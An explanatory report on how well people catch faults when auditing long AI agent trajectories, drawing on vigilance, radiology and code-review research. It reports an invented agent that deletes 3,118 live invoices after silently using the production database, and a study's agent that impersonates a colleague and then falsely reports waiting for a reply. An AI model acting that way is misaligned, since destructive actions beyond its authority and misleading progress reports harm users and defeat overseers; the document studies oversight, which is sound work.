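# Reviewer fatigue and the economics of human audit of long AI agent trajectories

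## What does a person check when reviewing an AI agent's work?

Human audit of AI agents means having people read the records that agents leave of their work, to find mistakes and harmful actions. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Its record can run to hundreds of steps. Most records contain nothing wrong, so reading them is tedious, and a person who has just read forty sound ones may give the next less attention than the first. This decline is called reviewer fatigue. The reading also takes paid hours, often those of skilled engineers, so an organisation that runs many agents has to decide how many records people will read, which ones, and how far to trust a clean result. The evidence comes from psychologists' work on sustained attention, studies of how programmers review each other's code, and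 a few recent experiments in which people oversee agents.

### What the record contains

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model writes out what to do next. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into an action, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats. One action and its result make up a step. The harness can also pause at chosen points until a person gives permission to continue.

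The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning text, each tool call and its result, and the final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Someone who reads only the agent's closing message can't check whether it is true.

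Suppose a company gives a coding agent the job of repairing a billing program whose monthly totals come out wrong. The run takes 200 steps and fills 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), which in ordinary prose would be about the length of a novel. One action, at step 140, does harm. The steps around it might look like this:

| Step | Reasoning text | Action | Result |
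|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | Check what still fails. | Run the tests | 212 pass, 2 fail |
| 139 | Both failures involve old invoices. There is a cleanup script. | Open the cleanup script | 34 lines; the script deletes invoices older than 90 days from the current database |
| 140 | Clearing the leftovers should fix this. | Run the cleanup script | Deleted 3,118 rows |
| 141 | Confirm. | Run the tests | 214 pass |
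| 142 | Record the change. | Edit the release notes | File saved |

Nothing here looks alarming unless the reader remembers step 61, when the agent pointed its settings at the company's live database to reproduce a customer's wrong total. It never changed them back, so the 3,118 rows were real invoices.

The example is invented, but its proportions are realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of 201 events from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Neither is a familiar kind of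 model error, and the damage came from how the steps combined.

### Before, after, or only the result

People can check an AI agent's run at three points, and which point they choose determines the faults they could notice. A fault here is anything in the trajectory that a careful, informed reviewer would want to stop, correct or report.

The earliest check comes just before an action, when an approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse it. A refusal at step 140 would have saved the invoices, which neither of the later checks can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way. Its original default settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as deliberately conservative, required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). But the person at the prompt lacks context. The request at step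 140 is to run a cleanup script, and the fact that makes it dangerous appeared 79 steps earlier. Approval also does little against faults that involve no risky action, such as a wrong assumption or a forgotten setting. After many harmless prompts, people also tend to approve without looking, a habit known as approval fatigue.

In an audit, a person reads all or part of the trajectory after the run. An audit is the best of the checks for understanding what went wrong, because the auditor can connect step 61 with step 140. It happens too late to stop the deletion, but it can still lead to a restored backup, a warning to customers, or a rule that keeps agents away from the live database.

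Some evidence suggests that trajectories contain what an auditor would need. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 68 of them, the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence but carried on. A language model annotated the runs, no person checked its labels, and most of the runs were far shorter than 200 steps. The figures also don't show whether a person reading the record would have noticed the contradiction. The same model judged that human review could have reached the fault in 31 of the 95 runs, but that it was not the most direct remedy in any of them. Nobody has rerun those cases with a human reviewer.

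The easiest way to check an agent's work is to look only at the finished product and ignore the trajectory. In the billing example, a colleague reads the changed code, runs the tests, sees that the totals are now correct and accepts the work. They may well catch a badly written function or a misread tax rule, perhaps more reliably than someone reading through the log. But they would miss the deleted invoices, because the deletion left no trace in the code.

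Wang and colleagues define this gap precisely. Task completion requires only that the final state meet the task's goal condition. Policy-compliant completion also requires that the agent have authority to take every action along the way, and that certain conditions, such as no loss of customer data, hold throughout. A product review can establish at most task completion. The billing run completes its task but fails the stricter test at one of its 200 steps.

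Reviewers can sometimes be misled about where a final answer came from. In 25 of 58 failed runs of one agent system in the same study, the model provider's content filter stopped the run early, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who read only that answer would have blamed an agent's reasoning for the failure.

Many users nonetheless check only the final product. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and several said they checked whether the result worked and read further only if it did not. Some kept prompting and approving throughout, so they would have seemed involved to an observer, but they paid little attention to what the agent was doing.

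### Counting what reviewers catch

How well any of these checks works comes down to a few counts. Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 trajectories, of which 20 contain a fault:

| | Reviewer marks as faulty | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty trajectories | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound trajectories | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The fault rate, p, is the share of trajectories that contain a fault, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, s, is the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty trajectory notices the fault, here 12 in 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound trajectories that the reviewer marks as faulty, here 49 in 980, or 5%.

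When few trajectories are faulty, most alarms can be false even if reviewers rarely raise them on sound work. These reviewers raised a false alarm on only one sound trajectory in twenty, but there were so many more sound trajectories than faulty ones that false alarms outnumbered real finds by about four to one. Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure. The reviewers reached the right verdict on 943 of the 1,000 trajectories, but a colleague who passed them all unread would have been right on 980.

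A real team sees only the bottom row, which shows that reviewers flagged 61 trajectories and passed 939. It can investigate the 61, but the eight misses look like the rest of the 939, so the team cannot calculate p or s from ordinary review results.

If reviewers read a random fraction f of the trajectories, they can expect to catch f × s of the faulty ones, where s is the detection rate above. At that rate, reading one in ten would catch 6% of them.

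A reviewer's detection rate can be low because they cannot tell faulty work from sound work, or because they are too reluctant to report what they notice. An auditor who does not know that one settings file controls both the test database and the live one will read step 140 as routine housekeeping, and telling them to be stricter will not help. Another auditor may find the 3,118 rows suspicious but let them pass, because the last three times they raised a similar question, it came to nothing and annoyed the engineers. This auditor had enough evidence to report a concern, but required too much before speaking up.

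The detection rate alone cannot separate these cases, but the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together can. Imagine another reviewer of the same 1,000 trajectories who catches 16 of the 20 faults and also flags 147 sound ones. That is 80% detection against 60%, which looks like sharper eyesight. False alarms, however, have tripled to 15%. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements in psychology, compares reviewers with a quantity written d′:

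d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who flags at random has a d′ of zero, however many items they flag. Both reviewers in the example have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, but the second is readier to call an item faulty. Better evidence or training helps reviewers who can't tell the difference, while reluctance to flag calls for changing the consequences a reviewer faces for raising a flag or missing a fault.

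### How much rests on people today

Teams that deploy AI agents rely heavily on human checking. Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They report that 68% of these systems run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes, 47% run for fewer than five, and 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite the 68% and 74% figures in arguing that the quality of oversight is limited by how much attention reviewers can spare.

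The survey's figures are less reliable than they look. All questions were optional, and the step figure is based on 60 answers and the evaluation figure on 31. Respondents to the evaluation question could choose several methods, and 52% reported using language models as judges, many of them alongside people. The 74% (23 teams) therefore includes every team that uses human evaluation at all, so saying they "primarily" use it somewhat overstates the result. The human evaluators check whether outputs are correct, which is closer to product review than to audit. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

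Still, their 20 interviews with development teams are consistent with the survey. Teams deliberately keep runs short, giving up some capability for more control. In one case, an agent proposes repairs to a live system and engineers approve each one before it takes effect. A person can read everything in a ten-step run, but the billing run is twenty times as long, and review habits developed on short runs may not work at that length.

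Usage data suggest that human oversight is less common on complex tasks than on simple ones. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and "in some way" could include many kinds of involvement, but the difference is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

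Claude Code has since moved away from step-by-step approval. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the company set 14 August 2026 as the date to switch customers on three of its plans by default to a mode with far fewer prompts. In that mode, Claude makes the permission decisions, and automated safeguards check actions before they run. Software like this, which screens actions or whole trajectories and flags some of them, is called a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* supports the change with an experiment in which people stopped few of the dangerous commands they were shown. These users now mostly check the finished product and whatever part of the trajectory they choose to read.

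For some uses, the law will also require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

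## Why do people miss faults in long and mostly clean records?

Auditing AI agents means looking for rare faults in long records that are mostly clean. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly with radar screens, X-ray images and simple laboratory displays. They have found several reasons why people miss things even when they try hard, though not all of these reasons hold up outside the laboratory.

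### Time on task

During the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked enemy submarines as their watch went on. They seemed highly motivated, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes the clock test that Mackworth devised and first reported in 1948. A pointer moved 0.3 inches every second around a blank clock face. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and the observer had to press a key when they saw this double jump. The full watch lasted two hours. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) puts the rate at 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one for every hundred movements of the pointer.

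In the first half-hour, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps. In the second they missed about 26%, and they got slightly worse after that, even though the task never got harder. Psychologists call this fall in detection, or the slowing of responses that often comes with it, the vigilance decrement. According to See, the decline in later experiments is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

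In signal detection terms, either sensitivity (d′) falls during the watch or observers become more reluctant to respond, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a sixty-year argument over which of these happens. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion shifted but d′ did not. In the same year Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a clear loss of d′ in observers watching a clock hand that paused briefly. By the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman had partly reconciled these results. In his account, d′ fell only when items came quickly, one every 2.5 seconds or less, and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The criterion tightened in every kind of task.

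In 1995, See and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the scatter in the data. The average decline was 0.71. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline. They concluded that a genuine loss of discrimination was much more common than earlier reviewers had thought.

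Only eight of the 138 conditions resemble log reading even loosely, because people judged symbols rather than brightness or loudness and had to compare each item with something they remembered. The decline was 0.76 in the five fast conditions and 0.78 in the three slow ones, close to the overall average. But eight conditions are not many, and a "symbol" in these experiments could be as simple as a blurred digit.

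A growing reluctance to flag items can also be mismeasured as a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues, whose critique Klein and Feltmate discuss, pointed out that observers in most modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. Suppose a reviewer at first catches 84% of faults and flags one sound item in 200, which gives a d′ of about 3.6, and later catches only 74%. If only the criterion has changed, the false-alarm rate should have fallen to about one in 600. But a session with 200 sound items has too few to distinguish those two rates. If the reviewer again flags one sound item, d′ comes out at 3.2, which wrongly suggests that the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

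Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by having people watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. For some participants the stream included lures, which named creatures without four legs and drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared targets only with lures, they found that the criterion shifted over time but sensitivity did not. Klein and Feltmate think this result doesn't justify dismissing sensitivity loss in all vigilance work. They also describe newer analyses that allow for lapses, when the observer isn't paying attention. In one large dataset, this adjustment removed the evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

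A reviewer might not understand the deletion at step 140 of the billing run, or might be reluctant to report it. A reviewer whose attention has lapsed might also scroll past it without taking it in, and changing the consequences of raising a flag would do little to prevent that.

### Worn out or bored?

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that people miss signals in vigilance tasks because every judgement about whether an item is a target draws on a limited supply of attention, and continuous watching leaves no time to replenish it. Psychologists had long thought that these tasks were too easy, and that observers missed signals because too little happened to keep them aroused. Grier et al. (2003) argue against this older account, noting that people who do these tasks report a substantial mental burden on the NASA Task Load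 Index, a standard questionnaire about perceived workload.

The rival view has shifted from low arousal to mindlessness to mind-wandering, but its central idea is still that attention drifts because the task does not hold it. The two accounts lead to different predictions about log reading. If reviewers run out of attention, they should decline fastest on dense trajectories, where they have to keep track of settings, file names and half-finished plans, and an easier log should slow the decline. If they get bored, they should miss the most in dull stretches, such as the fortieth uneventful test run, and a harder or more varied log might help. Boredom should also produce clusters of misses with no false alarms among them, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered flags nothing.

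Experiments support both explanations. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to hold back a response to certain items. Their accuracy fell from 59% in the first block to 50% in the fourth under high demand but stayed at around 65% under low demand, which favours depletion. But when Mackworth telephoned some observers after an hour to tell them to try harder, Shalev reports that their performance rose sharply, which would be odd if their attention had simply run out. (Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption and say that urging people to be attentive had no effect.) Feedback also helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. Feedback doesn't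 obviously restore a depleted resource, though it may make the work seem worth the effort.

Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain all the data, since each fits some of it and several processes probably operate at once. Long agent logs seem likely to both bore reviewers and strain their memory. Most of the billing run is monotonous, but to catch its one serious fault, the reader must remember a fact from step 61 for 79 steps.

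### When faults are rare

Mackworth's observers had one chance to see each double jump, whereas a log stays on the screen until the reader is done with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between the fleeting signals in vigilance experiments and the images that airport screeners and radiologists examine for as long as they choose. Work on visual search suggests that careful people may still miss rare faults even when they can take as long as they like.

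People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the best-known experiment on it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools and decided for themselves when to move on. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the bags held one, and about 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

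Part of the effect is sensible. Consider a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible. The best policy is to flag an item when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left side is how many times likelier the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is sound, and p is the fault rate. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the fault rate is 50%, the threshold is 1, so the reviewer should flag anything that looks more like a fault than not. At a fault rate of 2%, the threshold is 49. Under the standard bell-curve model, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 who makes as few errors as possible catches 83% of faults when half the items are faulty but only 14% when 2% are, even though their ability to tell faulty items from sound ones is the same. To bring the threshold back to 1 at the lower fault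 rate, a miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

People shift less than the formula recommends, but they do shift, even where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. An organisation that audits its agents would presumably accept many wasted queries to catch one deleted customer database. But the reviewer sees hundreds of sound trajectories and occasionally annoys an engineer with a needless query. The shift may also be linked to time on task. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 vigilance studies that attributes much of the decrement to learning, because observers start out expecting too many targets and respond less often as they discover how few there are.

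When targets are rare, people also give up and call the display clean sooner, which researchers describe as a lower quitting threshold. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers came from incomplete searches, where the eyes never landed near the tumour. The equivalent in a trajectory would be reading the first twenty steps and the last ten and skimming the rest. Some people in these experiments also get so used to answering "absent" that they press the key before they have finished looking, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

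Mind-wandering may contribute to misses when targets are rare, as well as when people have been on a task for a long time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention rather than to a deliberate change of strategy. Their participants came from the general population, and 10% is a high rate for real screening.

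Professionals can also miss more faults when faults are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-imaging service. They spread them over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The service missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of its 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, they missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

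The comparison is imperfect, since the two readings differed in setting as well as in rarity. But the radiologists believed the patients in the clinic were real, so they had more at stake there, and motivation should have pushed the result the other way. It's less clear that a changed criterion fully explains the result. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have dropped to about 10%. With 50 sound cases, that gap is only five readings, too few to settle much, but it would fit radiologists also ending their searches early.

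*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that airport screeners and drivers also miss targets because the targets are rare, and that this effect is hard to reduce. Attempts to reduce it, such as planting threats for airport screeners to find, are more relevant to how to run a review team than to why people miss things.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

Unlike radar blips and tumours, an agent's actions come from something like a colleague with a good record, and people treat the output of a reliable machine differently. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch over the result, which Mackworth's work suggests people can't do well for more than about half an hour. The person also gets less practice at the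 task and becomes worse at judging whether the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge also asked on what basis a person is supposed to overrule a machine that was brought in because it decides better or faster than people.

Automation complacency is the usual name for poor monitoring of a trusted system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced it in a 1993 experiment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected problems. They also had to notice when the automation failed. They caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures.

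That last result shows that complacency depends heavily on what else a person is doing. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears when people have to divide their attention among tasks, that experts and novices are both prone to it, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They connect complacency with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads people to overlook problems the system didn't report and to follow wrong recommendations.

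Reviewers can easily make both mistakes when reading a trajectory. At step 140, the agent writes that clearing the leftovers should fix the problem, and a reader who accepts this has less reason to ask which database the script will touch. The closing message reports 214 passing tests. If a monitor has already marked the run as clean, the reader has a second automated judgment in favour of moving on. Approval fatigue may be a version of the same problem, in which reviewers trust the agent more after each harmless request.

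Complacency and the prevalence effect overlap and may be impossible to separate in practice, because an agent that rarely fails also produces few faults to find. But the prevalence effect may still make a reviewer with nothing else to do miss faults because they are rare. Complacency should be worst for a developer who supervises an agent in one window while writing code in another.

### What experts do in practice

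Most vigilance experiments use volunteers who have no stake in the outcome and can't control the pace. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) looked for the vigilance decrement in real work, in England's national breast screening programme. Two readers there separately examine every woman's mammograms, in batches of a few dozen. If readers become less attentive during a batch, two who follow the same order will both be at their weakest near the end and may miss the same cancers. The trial used software to randomly assign some batches to be read in reverse by the second reader, so that the two would be fresh for different women. It covered 46 centres, 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women.

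Having readers work through a batch in opposite orders made no difference to cancer detection. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order, and they disagreed with each other about equally often. An individual reader was as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first, but the share of women sent for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the fortieth case.

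About 13% of the women in the reversed group didn't get the intended reading order, which would dilute any benefit. The batches were also short, since 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes to read, although most of the decline in vigilance seen in laboratory studies would have appeared by then. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied longer sessions by combining batches that a reader had examined without a 20-minute break between them. Some of these sessions ran to 200 cases, which is more than two hours' work for most readers. The researchers also had three years of follow-up, which revealed cancers that screening had not detected.

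Readers showed no significant fall in the share of cancers they caught. As they worked through 200 cases, their recall rate dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case from 74 seconds to 55. Accuracy improved because the women who were no longer recalled were overwhelmingly healthy. Recalls and reading times fell whether a batch was read in its original or reversed order, which helped to rule out the possibility that women later in the list were different.

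The study found no significant fall in cancer detection, but a small fall is still possible. It estimates that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 with every five further cases, which compounds to a decline of about 4% over 100 cases and 8% over 200. The confidence interval over 200 cases runs from a 21% decline to a 3% improvement. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat this as partly contrary evidence, but it is close to the 4% estimate. Neither study establishes that the decline is real, because the first study's confidence interval includes no change, and the Norwegian data excluded missed cancers and radiologists there may have set difficult cases aside for later. If the decline is real, it is much smaller than the one Mackworth found.

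Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain their findings with the same two mechanisms that researchers use to explain the effects of rarity. As a session goes on, readers end each search sooner and require more evidence to recall a woman. In England this may do little harm, because readers start out recalling women on minimal signs, and those are the recalls they drop. The same drift could help an audit team whose reviewers begin the morning by querying every oddity, but reviewers who only ever report flagrant faults will miss real ones if they become stricter.

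Control over the work probably matters too. Mammogram readers choose how long to look and when to rest. The 2024 paper describes a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of declining over time at low and medium workloads, but did decline when the workload was high.

These results don't show that very long days are safe. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked long shifts and heavy workloads to more major discrepancies. Late cases may differ from early ones in ways these comparisons don't account for, but the pattern is compatible with the breast-screening results, because two hours of self-paced reading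 differs from the eleventh hour of a shift.

### Does deciding wear people out?

Reviewers also have to make one decision after another, which many people believe is exhausting in itself. The idea of decision fatigue owes much of its fame to *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate jumped back up after the judges had eaten. The obvious reading was that tired judges defaulted to denying parole because it was the safe answer. The corresponding fear for audits is that tired reviewers default to deciding that a record looks fine.

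Critics offered other explanations for the curve. According to *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, some suggested that the order of cases was not random, so weaker ones may have come late in the session. Another critic showed by simulation how a statistical artefact could inflate the effect. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last rulings before the break will mostly be refusals, even if the judge never tires. These objections make the enormous size of the effect hard to believe, though neither proves that there was no effect.

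Other studies have reported similar patterns among doctors, who prescribe more antibiotics later in the day, and financial analysts, whose forecasts become less accurate as they issue more of them. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports the effect among a bank's credit officers, and argues that the criticisms of the parole study don't apply there because an electronic system assigned their cases.

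Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested the idea with data from 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. To reduce the risk of chance findings, they fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They compared nurses in the early afternoon, when shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had by then worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour. The phone system distributed callers among them more or less at random. If making decisions wears people out, the morning nurses should rely more on their own most common rating and rate cases as more urgent to be safe.

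Morning and afternoon nurses barely differed in their ratings. The odds that a morning nurse would choose their usual rating were 1.07 times those of an afternoon nurse, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.20, and the difference in urgency was 0.05 standard deviations. Comparisons before and after breaks also showed no fatigue effect. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. The full dataset held over 231,000 calls, but these tests used smaller subsets, the largest with 9,648.

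The nurses' records also show how a change in who is calling can easily look like decision fatigue. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, but different people phone a medical line at midnight. An audit team that plotted its flags by hour of the day would have the same problem if, say, the longest agent runs finished overnight.

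Andersson and colleagues measured which ratings nurses chose but could not tell whether the ratings were correct. Nurses also speak to a new person every few minutes, which is livelier than reading a log, so claims about fatigue in log reading need separate evidence. The study does undermine the idea that skilled people predictably drift towards a default answer within a single working day because they have made too many decisions.

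### From clocks and X-rays to trajectories

Reading a trajectory is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock, but it differs from both in what the reader has to remember.

| | Clock test | English breast screening | Reading a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | One movement a second, set by the machine | Set by the reader; median 36 seconds a case | Set by the reader, unless there is a quota |
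| Memory | The size of a normal movement | Little; the images stay in view | Facts from many steps earlier |
| Expertise | Little needed | At least 5,000 cases a year | Varies with the team |
| Feedback | None in the basic test | Test results, and reviews of missed cancers | Mostly on items the reviewer flagged |

The steep decline in detection within half an hour is the finding least likely to apply fully to trajectory review. It comes from tasks with high event rates and signals that vanish, and it shrinks or disappears when experts set their own pace. A manager can bring some of it back by setting an hourly quota of trajectories. The baggage screeners' results suggest that experts lose this protection when their workload is heavy.

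The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, should carry over almost unchanged to log review. It appears in self-paced work, with images that stay in view, and among trained professionals who care about the result. As a team's agents improve, its reviewers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the faults that remain. The size of the effect is uncertain, because searching a picture for a known kind of object differs from reading text for any of many possible faults. Early quitting could be worse in a log, because an unread line may contain a fact needed to understand a later one.

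The breast-screening results offer little reassurance about memory, because a radiologist can look back and forth between two images, while an auditor at step 140 has to recall step 61 or know to look for it. Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity in fast tasks that required comparison with a remembered standard, which gives some reason to expect similar trouble in audits. But remembering how bright a flash should be is much easier than remembering which database an agent is connected to. Even a fresh reader might fail at that, in which case shorter sessions would not help.

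Expertise probably protects reviewers from missing faults mainly in the kind of material they have practiced on. Experienced radiologists can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, and that impression guides the rest of their search. They learn to do this from thousands of similar images with known outcomes. A senior engineer may be excellent at judging code but have read few agent trajectories, and what looks normal in a trajectory changes with every new model.

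Compared with cancer screening, trajectory review is weakest on feedback. Screening readers learn from follow-up tests whether a woman they recalled had cancer, and their centres review cancers that came to light between screenings. People who audit agents learn when a flag was unnecessary, because an engineer tells them, but they usually get no signal when they miss a fault. This tends to teach them to flag less. It also makes them complacent about a reliable agent, because each result they pass, whether clean or faulty, seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary.

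## What do studies of code review show about length, speed and missed defects?

Code review, in which programmers check each other's work before it goes into a product, is the well-studied task most similar to trajectory audit. In both, reviewers read a technical text they didn't write, at their own pace and without knowing what might be wrong with it, and most of the lines are fine.

The two kinds of reader look at different material, though. A code reviewer usually reads a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes in each file. The programmer submits the diff as a pull request, and a colleague approves it or sends it back with comments. A diff shows the result of the work but not how the programmer got there, so it would contain no sign of the invoices deleted in the billing run.

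A code reviewer can also open the files in any order, or ask the author to split a large change into several small ones. An auditor of a trajectory can do neither, because the steps make sense only in sequence and the run is over before the audit starts. So although the finding that people miss more in longer texts may well apply to trajectories, a limit stated in lines of code has no obvious equivalent there.

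### Where the usual limits came from

Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal method of code inspection in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A team of about four people, including the programmer and a trained moderator, studied the code separately and then met to go through it together. Fagan reported a pace of roughly 150 lines an hour in these meetings, and advised stopping after two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At 150 lines an hour, the meetings alone take about 27 hours of staff time for every thousand lines. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* notes that few companies took up inspections, and that objectors complained of the time and cost.

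Programmers moved to a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen when it suits them. Most of the numerical advice about this style of review comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. Smart Bear Software ran the study using Code Collaborator, a code review tool it sold. According to the company's account in CMCrossroads, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software for ten months, producing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines of code.

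Smart Bear concluded that people should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers who went slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour fell below the average. The company said a team that kept to these limits would find 70% to 90% of the defects present. Even with this lighter kind of review, one person would need 8,000 hours to read 3.2 million lines at 400 lines an hour, or 16 hours a month for each of Cisco's 50 developers.

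### What the Cisco figures can't show

The study's one real strength was that the developers were working on production code rather than an academic exercise, as Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, pointed out in an interview with Dr. Dobb's. But nobody knew how many defects that code contained. The study divided the number of defects reviewers reported by the number of lines, which gives a density of reported defects. Calculating a detection rate requires the number of defects present, so the 70% to 90% figure can't have come from these counts alone.

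The number of defects found per thousand lines can fall as changes get bigger even if reviewers never miss anything. Suppose one programmer writes 200 lines of new logic with four mistakes in them, and another renames a variable throughout the program, which changes 2,000 lines and also introduces four mistakes. A perfect reviewer would report 20 defects per thousand lines on the first change and two per thousand on the second. This tenfold drop could be mistaken for reviewers paying less attention to larger changes.

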